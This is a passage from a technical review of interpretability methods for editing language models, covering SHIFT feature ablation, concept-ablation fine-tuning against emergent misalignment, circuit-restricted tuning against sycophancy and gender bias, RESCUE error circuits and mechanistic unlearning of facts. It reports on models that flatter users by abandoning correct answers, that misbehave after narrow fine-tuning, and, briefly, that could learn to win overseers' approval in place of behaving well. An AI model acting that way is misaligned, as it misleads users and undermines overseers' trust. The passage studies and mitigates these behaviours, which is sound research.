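| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Ablating random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered. The neuron comparison did much worse than SHIFT, despite the unfair advantage of using gender labels from the balanced set to choose the neurons. In Gemma, it left the classifier worse than before. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most responsible for gender also help to identify the profession.

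The table also shows what ablation cost. Let a be the profession accuracy on biographies that follow the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and b the accuracy on those that break it. For the second kind, the answer matches the gender exactly when the profession is wrong. The groups are equal in size, so

profession accuracy = (a + b)/2 and gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2.

Solving these equations for Gemma shows that SHIFT without retraining raised accuracy on biographies that break the pattern (b) from 35.8% to 74.5%, but lowered accuracy on those that follow it (a) from 99.6% to 77.5%. Some of that loss was inevitable, since gender helps predict profession in biographies that follow the pattern. But the classifier trained on balanced data reached 95.6% on the same biographies, so most of the loss came from damage to the profession signal.

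Retraining repaired that damage, bringing a to 97.4% and b to 92.6%. It used the same biased examples, in which gender still perfectly predicted the label. The bias did not return because the ablation had removed most of the gender information from the activations, leaving profession as the best signal for the linear classifier.

### What SHIFT needs instead of data

Fine-tuning on the training set alone can't solve this problem, because joint fine-tuning needs examples in which the unwanted behaviour occurs without the wanted one, and every example here fits both. With balanced examples, ordinary training does as well as SHIFT with retraining (last two rows of the table), so SHIFT is useful mainly when such examples are unavailable. Marks and colleagues mention datasets in which each class comes from a different source. They also mention the worry that an advanced model trained on human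 feedback could learn to win its overseers' approval when that approval and good behaviour earn the same reward.

Instead of balanced data, SHIFT requires SAEs for the model and a judge who knows what the task should depend on. The judge also has to recognise the unwanted cue in the features, and cannot recognise anything hidden in the SAEs' error terms. In the Pythia SAEs, the error terms made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

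A simpler method, concept bottleneck probing, also avoids the need for balanced data. It classifies each biography by how closely the model's activations resemble those for 20 hand-picked words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Its profession accuracy was 83.3% on Pythia and 90.2% on Gemma. On Gemma, it was more accurate than SHIFT without retraining, but not more accurate than SHIFT with retraining. Concept bottleneck probing requires someone to list the right concepts in advance, whereas SHIFT can in principle expose a cue nobody expected. The biography experiment didn't test that advantage, because the researchers planted the gender cue themselves.

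### Whether the task is too easy

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, found that much of the effect came from ablating features for individual words. It split the 55 features ablated in Pythia into 10 at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token, and 45 from later parts of the model. Ablating the 10 gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from ablating all 55. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% and only 58.5%.

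The post then tried a method without SAEs, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies. A linear classifier on Pythia's layer 1 activations reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% in the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. On layer 4, which the original experiment used, deletion reached only 86.5%, so SHIFT did better there, but a developer who knew about the gender cue could use layer 1 instead. The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test, not that SHIFT is a bad method, and calls for tests on concepts such as sycophancy versus correctness.

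Later work has reproduced the result but has not answered this objection. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reran SHIFT on the same biographies alongside its own method for finding circuits, and the two gave similar profession accuracies. Images are a better test in one respect, because there are no words to delete. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studied seven classes of images with known spurious cues, such as graffiti for "freight car". For each class, it ablated one feature that a person had picked from the circuit for a single image. The model relied less on the cue, with minimal loss of overall accuracy, so a feature found in one image also mattered in others.

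### Replacing the human judge

A person can read 67 features, but larger circuits would need an automatic judge. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They gave it the five texts that most activated each feature and the five tokens the feature most promoted, and it scored the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. Agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. These scores may overstate the agreement, because the researchers had adjusted the prompt by looking at cases where the ratings differed.

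The model's typical mistake was to give a related feature a score of 0. If a judge misses a feature's link to profession, SHIFT ablates it even though the classifier needs it. A human judge also makes mistakes, but the biography results suggest that they were minor in that case. On Pythia, the person's choices did as well as choices made with gender labels, and on Gemma they were less than five percentage points behind.

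*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, turned the procedure into an automatic benchmark called spurious correlation removal. It usually skips the judge and ablates the features that contribute most to a second classifier, trained to predict the unwanted cue. That requires labels for the cue, which SHIFT was meant to do without. The score is

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with the right training data − original accuracy),

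so 1 means that ablation recovered all the lost accuracy. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scores 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma.

The benchmark's results on Gemma-2-2B are similarly modest. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it on a widely used SAE with about 65,000 features. Ablating the top 10 features scored 0.174 and the top 500 scored 0.351, averaged over five runs. The benchmark does not retrain the classifier after ablation (*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, 2026), so these scores don't reflect the retraining that made SHIFT work on Gemma.

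Chanin also found that the benchmark is a poor guide to the quality of an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier seen scores rise during training, on average, with 50 features ablated, but Chanin found that with 500 ablated, scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data with known true features, scores with many features ablated correlated negatively with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has isolated the unwanted concept. Chanin's findings don't undermine the biography results, which measured accuracy directly.

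### When features split or mix concepts

SHIFT works best when one feature corresponds to one concept, but SAE features often don't. A concept can be split across many features, as gender was in the Pythia circuit, where separate features responded to pronouns and to gendered names. The judge then has to find nearly all of them, because the classifier can still use the cue through any that remain. The judge also never sees features below the circuit's threshold.

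A feature that mixes two concepts is harder to fix. If one feature responds to both women and nursing, the judge must either keep some bias or lose some of the profession signal. SAEs are most likely to mix concepts that often occur together, and a classifier is most likely to confuse those same concepts. *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that correlated features break narrow SAEs (those with relatively few features). Wider SAEs may separate such concepts better, but they give the judge more features to read.

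*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained more specialised SAEs to capture rare concepts and applied SHIFT to the biographies again. The new features explained some of what a general-purpose SAE had left in its error terms. The paper chose up to 200 features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, without a human judge, so the experiment shows what better features could achieve if the judge chose well.

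The original method is hard to scale because it puts an SAE on every attention, MLP and residual layer. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports significant problems in extending it beyond Gemma-2-2B. But Karvonen and colleagues found that a single SAE of a newer design was enough for good performance on their version of the task.

### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT has to ablate the features every time the model runs. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the ablation only during training. As *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes it, the developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model and records how its activations change. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of change, or an SAE then breaks these changes into parts, and someone picks out the directions that represent an unwanted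 concept. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the same task with those directions removed. For a single direction u of length 1, this replaces each activation x with

x − (x · u)u.

Ablating a concept from a model's activations during training prevents the concept from affecting the output through those activations. Strengthening the model's reliance on it then does little to improve the fit to the training examples, so the model has to fit them in some other way. The developer switches the ablation off after training, which leaves an ordinary set of weights and makes the method suitable for models that others will download.

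The method's main test has been emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that Casademunt and colleagues reduced this misbehaviour about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. These models are far larger than those in the biography experiment, and the unwanted behaviour is much broader than a gender cue. The same paper objects that the method needs an SAE and human interpretation for each model, and favours stopping the fine-tuning early instead. Principal component analysis removes the need for an SAE, but someone still has to interpret the directions it finds.

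Other work tries to automate the choice of features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the SAE features in GPT-4o whose activity rose most after misaligned fine-tuning, and found that steering fine-tuned models away from such features suppressed the misbehaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also compares a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, but uses the features it finds to constrain a new training run. Unlike SHIFT, both methods need a measurable example of the misbehaviour, so the problem must be known in advance.

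The choice of features also matters during training. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked SAE features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The improvement therefore did not come merely from restricting what the model could learn.

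Training with an ablation can also succeed where ablation alone fails. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a model had learned to produce content that its training data warned against. Setting four features associated with this behaviour to zero during text generation left the rate of such output at 88%. Fine-tuning with the features set to zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. The paper's explanation is that other pathways compensated for the missing features until training changed the weights. Further training can remove a behaviour by itself, so confirming that the ablation made the difference would require a comparison with the same fine-tuning without ablation.

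## Fine-tuning only the parameters in the circuit

Ablation can only remove information. This is enough when the model behaves well without that information, as the biography classifier did after losing most of its access to gender. But if a model miscalculates a 20% discount, deleting the faulty calculation does not give it a correct one. Circuit-restricted fine-tuning aims to replace the faulty computation. The developer locates a circuit, trains only its parameters on examples of the right behaviour and freezes all the others. Unlike a mask, this changes the weights themselves.

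Freezing most of the model should protect its other abilities, but the protection is incomplete. Retraining one head changes the input to every later component, and any other behaviours the head contributed to can change too. A small change may do little damage wherever it is made, so comparing the method with LoRA or with training random parts of the model is more informative than comparing it with full fine-tuning.

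### Attention heads linked to sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested one form of it by asking chat models a question, objecting to the answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asking for a final answer. Llama-2-13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 81.11%.

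To find the heads responsible, they replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on a prompt in which the user agreed with the answer. They measured how much this lowered the model's preference for starting its reply with "Apologies" instead of "Yes, I'm sure". The most influential head lowered it by only 5.1%, and about 4% of heads had a noteworthy effect. Mean-ablating the top heads one after another reduced the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%, but accuracy after the objection rose much less, from 30% to 40% or 44% (the paper gives both figures).

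Their method, supervised pinpoint tuning, trains only the top 32 heads in models with 7 billion parameters, the top 64 in the 13-billion model and the top 192 in the 70-billion model. Full fine-tuning used the same examples, in which the assistant defends a correct first answer but apologises for a wrong one and revises it. The table gives results for the original model, full fine-tuning and pinpoint tuning, in that order. StrategyQA tests reasoning, GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics and HumanEval tests programming.

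| Model | Parameters trained in pinpoint tuning | Correct answers kept after objection (%) | StrategyQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 21.2 / 80.0 / 80.3 | 37.0 / 20.1 / 43.8 | 24.7 / 14.6 / 23.5 | 16.5 / 2.4 / 17.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.3% | 18.9 / 84.1 / 86.7 | 64.2 / 60.9 / 65.3 | 33.9 / 25.3 / 35.5 | 23.2 / 18.3 / 20.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.6% | 23.7 / 86.1 / 91.3 | 56.9 / 56.0 / 63.8 | 49.5 / 45.3 / 51.2 | 37.8 / 8.9 / 36.6 |
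| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 63.6 / 78.5 / 84.7 | 65.8 / 8.2 / 66.7 | 42.6 / 32.5 / 43.8 | 29.3 / 20.1 / 36.0 |

Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy at least as much as full fine-tuning in every model and did far less damage. But other methods that change little also did well when Chen and colleagues compared several of them on Llama-2-13B.

| What they trained | Stood by correct answers without apologising (%) | Correct answers kept (%) | GSM8K (%) |
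|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| All parameters | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 |
| Top 64 heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads (mean of five runs) | 60.1 | 74.1 | not reported |
| LoRA on the whole model | 70.0 | 79.7 | 37.9 |
| LoRA on the top 64 heads | 86.3 | 86.2 | 36.9 |

Tuning random heads achieved about 81% of the improvement in how often the model kept its correct answers, so choosing the right heads accounted for only the remaining fifth. Applying LoRA to the whole model preserved mathematical ability slightly better than pinpoint tuning did, but left more sycophancy. The lack of damage therefore came mainly from making a small change, and locating the heads made that change more effective, especially in combination with LoRA.

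The selected heads also do more than produce apologies. On average, they put slightly more attention on the rest of the conversation than on the user's objection. After these heads were trained, 47.0% of the model's first answers, given before any objection, were correct, compared with 49.5% after training random heads. Training the most influential MLP block along with the selected heads lowered the accuracy of first answers to 43.6%.

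Pinpoint tuning and full fine-tuning both taught the model to withstand one kind of objection, but they barely reduced other kinds of sycophancy. On survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, the original model chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 83.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% after pinpoint tuning and 80.7% after full fine-tuning.

Another weakness of pinpoint tuning is that its effect may depend on the instructions in the prompt. In an independent test, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applied the method to SmolLM3-3B, training 32 of its 576 heads with LoRA, and measured how often the model's answer to a true-or-false question changed when the prompt included a user's opinion. Tuning reduced this from 24% to 3% with the instructions used in training, but it was still 19% with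 instructions that also asked the model to predict how many people would answer "true". With those added instructions, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when the opinion was present and by 15 when it was absent.

LoRA trained on the same questions, but not restricted to selected heads, reduced the rate to 1% and 2% under the two sets of instructions and did not reduce accuracy. In this experiment, restricting the training made the result less durable. Mytsyk and colleagues used only 100 test questions and trained each model once, so small differences could be due to chance, but a fall of 15 points is hard to explain that way.

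Chen and colleagues suggested that future work use neurons instead of whole heads, and *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) does so in models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It trains a linear classifier to detect sycophancy from SAE features, maps the classifier's weights back onto neurons, and fine-tunes the roughly 3% of neurons with the largest weights. This selects neurons whose activity correlates with sycophancy, but they form a circuit only if they also cause sycophancy, and establishing that requires an intervention.

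### Attention heads linked to gender bias

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) had earlier applied the same idea to gender stereotypes in GPT-2 Small. The study used 5,083 sentences such as "The nurse said that", which the model tends to continue with the stereotypical pronoun. It paired each sentence with one that called for the opposite pronoun, such as "The man said that", and compared three ways of finding the attention heads that carry gender information to the end of the sentence.

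- Causal mediation analysis replaces one head's output with its output on the paired sentence and measures the change in the pronoun probabilities. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects.
- ACDC searches for a circuit edge by edge.
- DiffMask+, their own method, trains a mask over all heads at once. It looks for a few replacements that change the pronoun as much as possible while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible.

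The three methods' selections had five heads in common, and most of the selected heads were in the last layers. Chintam and colleagues then fine-tuned different parts of the model on natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. Ten heads contain less than 2% of the model's parameters.

The table shows the percentage improvement over the original model, averaged over five runs, so negative numbers mean the model got worse. CrowS-Pairs covers many gender stereotypes, WinoBias tests which of two occupations the model links to a pronoun, and Professions is the dataset used to find the heads. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in a bias score.

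| Parts trained | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | −44.2 | −1.4 | 4.6* | 2.3 |
| Last four attention layers | −12.6 | −0.2 | 4.2* | 3.2* |
| Ten random heads | −17.0 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | −16.6 | 3.5* | 1.4 | 1.9* |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | −17.5 | 4.8* | 0.9 | 2.9* |

Training ten heads did much less harm than training the full model, but selecting the heads rather than picking them at random made no difference to perplexity. As with sycophancy, choosing the right heads made the training more effective, though here that depended on the test. On CrowS-Pairs, only the selected heads reduced bias, and the best result lowered the rate of preferring the stereotypical sentence from 58% to 55% (50% would mean no preference). On WinoBias, the selected heads did no better than random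 ones, and training the full model or the last four attention layers worked best.

Chintam and colleagues suggest that components behind one form of gender bias may not contribute to another. Their search used short sentences about professions, so it may have missed the heads that matter for WinoBias. An earlier study that used WinoBias for its search found heads in the middle layers instead.

They also trained the whole ACDC circuit, including its MLP blocks and embedding layers. Perplexity rose by 38.8%, almost as much as with full fine-tuning, and bias on CrowS-Pairs did not improve. Training only the circuit's attention heads gave better results on both measures. A complete circuit includes parts that many other behaviours need, so it can be too large a target for training.

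### How RESCUE finds an error circuit

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, try to correct wrong answers in mathematics and medicine rather than weaken a tendency such as sycophancy or bias. They define an error circuit as a sparse set of units whose suppression corrects the model's failures while preserving its behaviour on questions it already answers correctly. A unit is the number produced by one row of one of the three weight matrices in an MLP block, so it is smaller than a head or an MLP block. Their two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each have about a million such rows.

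By this definition, an error circuit is closer to a cut than to the sufficient subgraphs that most discovery methods search for. The rows need not reveal how the error arises, as long as switching them off leads to the right answer.

The method first runs the model on training questions. The questions it answers correctly, paired with its own answers, form the clean set, which is used as the retain set. For each wrong answer, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites only the faulty steps. In one example, the model took 20% off a $200 leaf blower by subtracting $20, and Gemini changed that step to subtract $40 and corrected the total.

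**Searching for rows.** The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts a number z for each row. This number determines how much of the row's output the model keeps:

m = 1 − c, where c = 2σ((z₀ − z)/τ) − 1, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and τ sets how quickly c responds to z. Each z starts at z₀, which gives m = 1, so the search begins with the original model. When (z₀ − z)/τ reaches 2, m has fallen to about 0.24. The search minimises

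L(corrected answers) + λ₁ · L(clean set) + λ₂ · (average m) + S.

The third term adds slight pressure to switch rows off, and a fixed limit applies to how many can be switched off in each matrix. S favours rows whose removal helps with the errors and keeps rows that the clean answers depend on. The model always runs with each m rounded to 0 or 1, but the gradients treat m as continuous. Rounding throughout avoids a problem with the GPT-2 toxicity mask, where rounding at the end could change the behaviour the search had optimised.

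**Refining the mask by reinforcement learning.** In the search so far, the model predicts each token of a fixed text from the correct preceding tokens. When the model writes its own solution, an early mistake can lead it away from that text, and different rows may matter. Liu and colleagues therefore let the masked model write four answers to each question. They score each answer on its final result and on the quality of its reasoning, which another language model rates. An answer's advantage is its score minus the mean of the four scores, divided by their standard deviation.

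For example, scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the good answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each bad one gets −0.58. Training then changes the mask to make the good answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four scores are equal, the advantages are zero and provide no training signal, so the method relies more on the corrected texts. Throughout this stage, the method removes any part of an update that conflicts with the clean set and returns to an earlier mask if performance drops too far.

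**Pruning and training.** Liu and colleagues next switch groups of rows back on, starting with those the mask suppressed least. A group stays on if accuracy on both the errors and the clean set remains within a small tolerance. The rows still off at the end form the error circuit. To repair the model, they train changes to these rows on the corrected answers, giving extra weight to the tokens of the final answer, and add the changes to the original weights.

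### Repairs in mathematics and medicine

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues collected varied errors on GSM8K training questions and looked for a single circuit responsible for them. The circuit they found contained 1.49% of the eligible rows in Qwen and 1.40% in Llama. The last column below is the average over eight other benchmarks, most of them on reading, common sense and mathematics. "First search only" means they trained the circuit found before reinforcement learning and pruning.

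| Model | Training | GSM8K (%) | Eight other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 80 | 66.63 |
| | LoRA | 88 | 66.75 |
| | First search only | 87 | 65.00 |
| | RESCUE | 91 | 66.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 73 | 62.38 |
| | LoRA | 50 | 56.63 |
| | First search only | 73 | 60.00 |
| | RESCUE | 77 | 61.25 |

RESCUE produced the highest GSM8K accuracy on both models and preserved most of their other abilities. On MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy rose from 75% to 78% and Llama's fell from 48% to 47%. Llama's largest loss was on multi-step arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 73% to 68%.

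The gain from training over ablation varies by model and test set. Ablating the circuit raised GSM8K accuracy to 84% in Qwen and 76% in Llama. Training then added seven points in Qwen but only one in Llama, so for Llama, at least, most of the improvement on this benchmark did not require a new computation. On the collected errors, ablation reached 50.5% in Qwen and 69.0% in Llama, and training reached 53.5% and 75.5%.

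Liu and colleagues also built five sets of 100 problems for each model, each based on one recurring mistake, such as forgetting to drop the lowest score before taking an average. Ablating a separate circuit for each set raised accuracy from 0–4% to 76–94% in Qwen and from 1–36% to 92–95% in Llama. These circuits contained less than 0.8% of the rows.

They then repaired the five mistakes one after another in the same model, as a developer might when users report new errors. Average accuracy over the five sets rose from 1.8% to 90.8% in Qwen and from 19.6% to 92.6% in Llama, and no later repair lowered accuracy on an earlier set by more than eight points. After all five repairs, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K was still 80%, and Llama's had risen from 73% to 76%. However, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 48% to 42%, and its average on the eight other benchmarks fell by two points.

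For medicine, they used MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The repaired models answered 78.5% (Qwen) and 81.0% (Llama) of the collected errors correctly, up from 3% and 0%. LoRA reached about 65% with both models. But accuracy on the public MedMCQA benchmark rose only from 59% to 60% in Qwen and stayed at 59% in Llama. Medical questions often test separate facts, so learning the answer to one may not help with others.

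Liu and colleagues report that their repaired models retained 99.4% of their performance on the eight other benchmarks, averaged over 20 repairs. Fourteen of these repairs targeted a single recurring mistake in an otherwise unedited model. Broader repairs could reduce performance more. After the medical repair, Llama's average on these benchmarks fell from 62.38% to 59.75%.

### How far the repairs generalise

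The high scores on the collected errors were measured partly on the questions used to find and train the circuits. In the sets based on one mistake, 80 of the 100 problems were training problems. When a model solved 93 of the 100 after ablation, at least 13 of those were among the 20 held-out problems, so the improvement extended beyond the training set. But a score of 76 could come entirely from training problems. The mixed GSM8K set used three quarters of its questions for training, so Llama's 75.5% after repair provides almost no evidence about new questions.

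A mask of this size could memorise a great deal. Specifying the 12 cuts in GPT-2 took only about 133 bits. Qwen's smallest error circuit contains 0.26% of about a million rows, and specifying those rows takes roughly 27,000 bits. That is more than 300 bits for each training problem, while storing a three-digit answer takes about 10 bits. The argument that a few cuts must act on something the examples have in common is therefore much weaker for RESCUE.

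Rephrased problems are a better test. Gemini reworded the problems but kept the numbers, solution and answer. Liu and colleagues then reused the circuits they had already found, ablating them on the reworded problems. Accuracy rose by an average of only 15 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 74 to 91 on the original wording. In Llama the average gain was 46.2 points, though it ranged from 18 to 66 for individual mistakes.

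Some of Qwen's errors also depended on the wording before any editing. On problems with misleading premises, the unedited model scored 2% on the original versions and 28% on the rephrased ones. Ablation raised these scores to 93% and 42%. Even the gain on rephrased problems may be partly due to memorisation, because most of them had the same answers as training problems.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the whole search on rephrased problems for two mistakes per model, ablation reached 94–96%. This could mean that different wordings involve different rows, or that the search is flexible enough to fit almost any set of 100 similar problems. Either way, a developer can't assume that a circuit found with one wording covers the mistake in general. These tests used ablation, so they also don't show how well the retrained models handle new wording.

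The public GSM8K benchmark doesn't have this problem, since its questions were not part of the training data. However, Qwen's accuracy on it also rose after the repair that used medical questions, from 80% to 86%. LoRA on the same medical examples raised it to 85%. More than half of the 11-point gain from the mathematics repair may therefore have little to do with repairing mathematical errors. Training on short, orderly solutions may have taught Qwen to state its final answer in a form that the benchmark's software recognises.

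### Whether the comparison with LoRA is fair

On Llama, LoRA lowered GSM8K accuracy from 73% to 50%, even though the training examples were corrected GSM8K solutions. It also lowered accuracy on multi-step arithmetic from 73% to 38%. The most likely cause is a poor choice of learning rate or training length, so RESCUE's 27-point lead over LoRA on this model is weak evidence of what careful fine-tuning could achieve. In the medical experiment, LoRA lowered Llama's score on the target benchmark by only two points, and Chen and colleagues saw GSM8K accuracy improve when they used LoRA to reduce sycophancy.

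The comparison on Qwen is more credible, with 91% for RESCUE and 88% for LoRA, but each result comes from a single random seed. All the benchmark scores are whole percentages, and the reported averages are exactly the averages of those whole numbers. Liu and colleagues must either have rounded the scores before averaging them or tested each benchmark on about 100 questions, in which case the lead would be three questions.

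RESCUE also doesn't necessarily train fewer numbers than LoRA. Each selected row in Qwen has at least 4,096 weights, so the mixed-error circuit contains more than 60 million weights. At 65,536 numbers per matrix, as in the earlier example, LoRA would have to be applied to almost a thousand matrices to train that many.

The length of training can also affect such comparisons. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) used attribution scores to choose which heads and MLP blocks to train on image tasks. This method was more accurate than six others at every shared checkpoint up to 35 passes through the data, but at its best checkpoint its accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the best alternative's. A well-chosen circuit may help a model learn faster without improving the final result, and a comparison that stops early would favour it. The models were learning new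 tasks, so these results are only indirect evidence about removing a behaviour.

RESCUE tested random controls only for ablation, where they did much worse than the located circuits. It did not train an equally large random set of rows on the same corrected answers. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides CircuitKIT, software that makes such comparisons easier. CircuitKIT stores the results of 13 discovery methods in one format, so a researcher can change the method that locates the circuit while keeping the training the same.

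## Editing where information is looked up instead of where it is read out

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues compared methods for choosing which parts of a model to train, while keeping the training itself the same. They edited facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Edits in different places often looked equally successful on the original prompt, but some failed when the question took another form.

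Guo and colleagues blame the way most automatic methods search for components. These methods, which they call output tracing, score a component by how much changing it affects the model's output. Examples are ACDC, causal tracing (which patches single components) and attribution patching (a faster gradient approximation of causal tracing). The researchers argue that such scores favour the parts that read a fact out over the parts that supply it. Editing the parts that read it out leaves the fact in the model, where another prompt or a little training can recover it.

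### Two stages of factual recall

When a language model completes the prompt "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of", MLP blocks in the early layers add attributes of the player, including his sport, to the residual stream at his name. Later attention heads and MLP blocks then carry the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into the word "basketball". The first stage is called fact lookup and the second is called attribute extraction.

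An MLP block can work as a lookup table because its output is a weighted sum, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, write in roughly this form:

M(x) = m₁(x)·v₁ + m₂(x)·v₂ + …

Here mᵢ(x) is the activity of the i-th neuron on the input x, and vᵢ is a fixed vector that this neuron adds to the residual stream. Neurons that respond to a player's name can therefore add vectors that represent basketball.

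Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested whether extraction depends on the first stage. They replaced the subject's representation with one from an earlier layer, before the MLP blocks had finished adding to it. This lowered the rate at which attention extracted the right attribute by up to 50%. The second stage also makes the right attribute more prominent. The attribute ranked about 1,000th on average when they read the subject's representation directly as a prediction of the next word, but first in the output of the attention layer that extracted it.

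Extraction components serve many facts and act directly on the output, so patching one has a large effect. Lookup is spread over several layers, and each contributes a little. If fine-tuning changes an extraction head so that the sentence about LeBron James ends in "golf", the model's representation of him still contains basketball, and other heads may extract it when the model answers a multiple-choice question.

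The automatic methods did sometimes select parts of the lookup stage. Attribution patching tended to select later MLP blocks in all three models that Guo and colleagues studied, but causal tracing also selected some early ones, especially in Gemma-2-9B. In one edit of 16 facts, the parts chosen by attribution patching contained 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. For causal tracing, the figures were 30% and 36%.

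### Finding the lookup layers by hand

For the sports facts, Guo and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the activations after a given layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so the researchers treated the MLP blocks in those layers as the lookup stage. They left out attention heads, although some after layer 2 also affected how the model represented the sport, because heads can have many other roles.

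Probes were not useful for CounterFact, a dataset of varied facts, because the answers do not fall into a few categories. The researchers instead used two rounds of path patching, which corrupts the signal from one component to another and leaves all other paths unchanged.

1. They patched the direct path from each head and MLP block to the output, and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. The components with large effects made up the extraction stage.
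2. They patched the path from each MLP block to those extraction components. The blocks that changed the preference most, by more than 0.02, made up the lookup stage.

The second round still measures an effect on the output, but only the part that passes through the extraction stage. It therefore differs less from output tracing than you might expect from the names. Since a circuit made of edges also records which components act through which others, a program could perhaps carry out both rounds. In this study, people chose the method for each dataset and interpreted the results, so its success does not show that automatic discovery works.

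The lookup stage is also large. In the breakdown for 16 facts, it had 1.13 billion parameters, more than a tenth of the model. The circuits that other researchers fine-tuned to reduce sycophancy, bias and mathematical errors mostly contained less than 2% of their models' parameters.

### The edits and the controls

The sports dataset covers 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. Guo and colleagues used only those CounterFact facts to which the model gave a probability above 50%.

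| Task | What they edited | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete editing | 16 or 64 athletes from any sport | One of the other two sports, at random |
| Full-sport editing | All athletes in one sport | Golf |
| Sport unlearning | All athletes in one sport | None |
| CounterFact editing | 16 or 64 facts | A false answer |
| Sequential CounterFact editing | 64 facts in four batches of 16 | A false answer |

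To edit facts, they trained only the selected parts to minimise

λ₁ · L(new answers) + λ₂ · L(other facts) + λ₃ · L(ordinary text).

For sport unlearning, they replaced the first term with one based on log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct sport. This term pushes p towards zero but, unlike the gradient ascent term, changes little as p falls further once it is small.

They compared the lookup layers with the components selected by causal tracing and attribution patching, and with four controls: all components, all MLP blocks, random components and random MLP blocks. Training all components amounts to ordinary joint fine-tuning. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections had equal numbers of parameters.

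Learning rates were tuned for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the unrestricted model, and the other selections reused those rates. Since the best rate depended heavily on the selection, some of the controls might have done better with rates tuned for them. The tuning did not use the robustness tests, so it did not directly favour any selection on them.

### Asking the question another way

All the selections of components did about equally well on most edits when tested with the training prompt, but they differed on multiple-choice questions. In athlete editing, models edited in the lookup layers chose the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. On CounterFact, lookup edits also generalized best to multiple-choice questions and usually to reworded prompts, and they changed similar facts slightly less. After sequential editing, however, random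 components did better on reworded prompts. In full-sport editing, most selections did about equally well overall, though the lookup layers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

The table gives the results of unlearning basketball, as percentages of correct answers. The first and third columns of figures should be low and the other two high. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

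| Parts trained | Basketball, original prompt | Other sports | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
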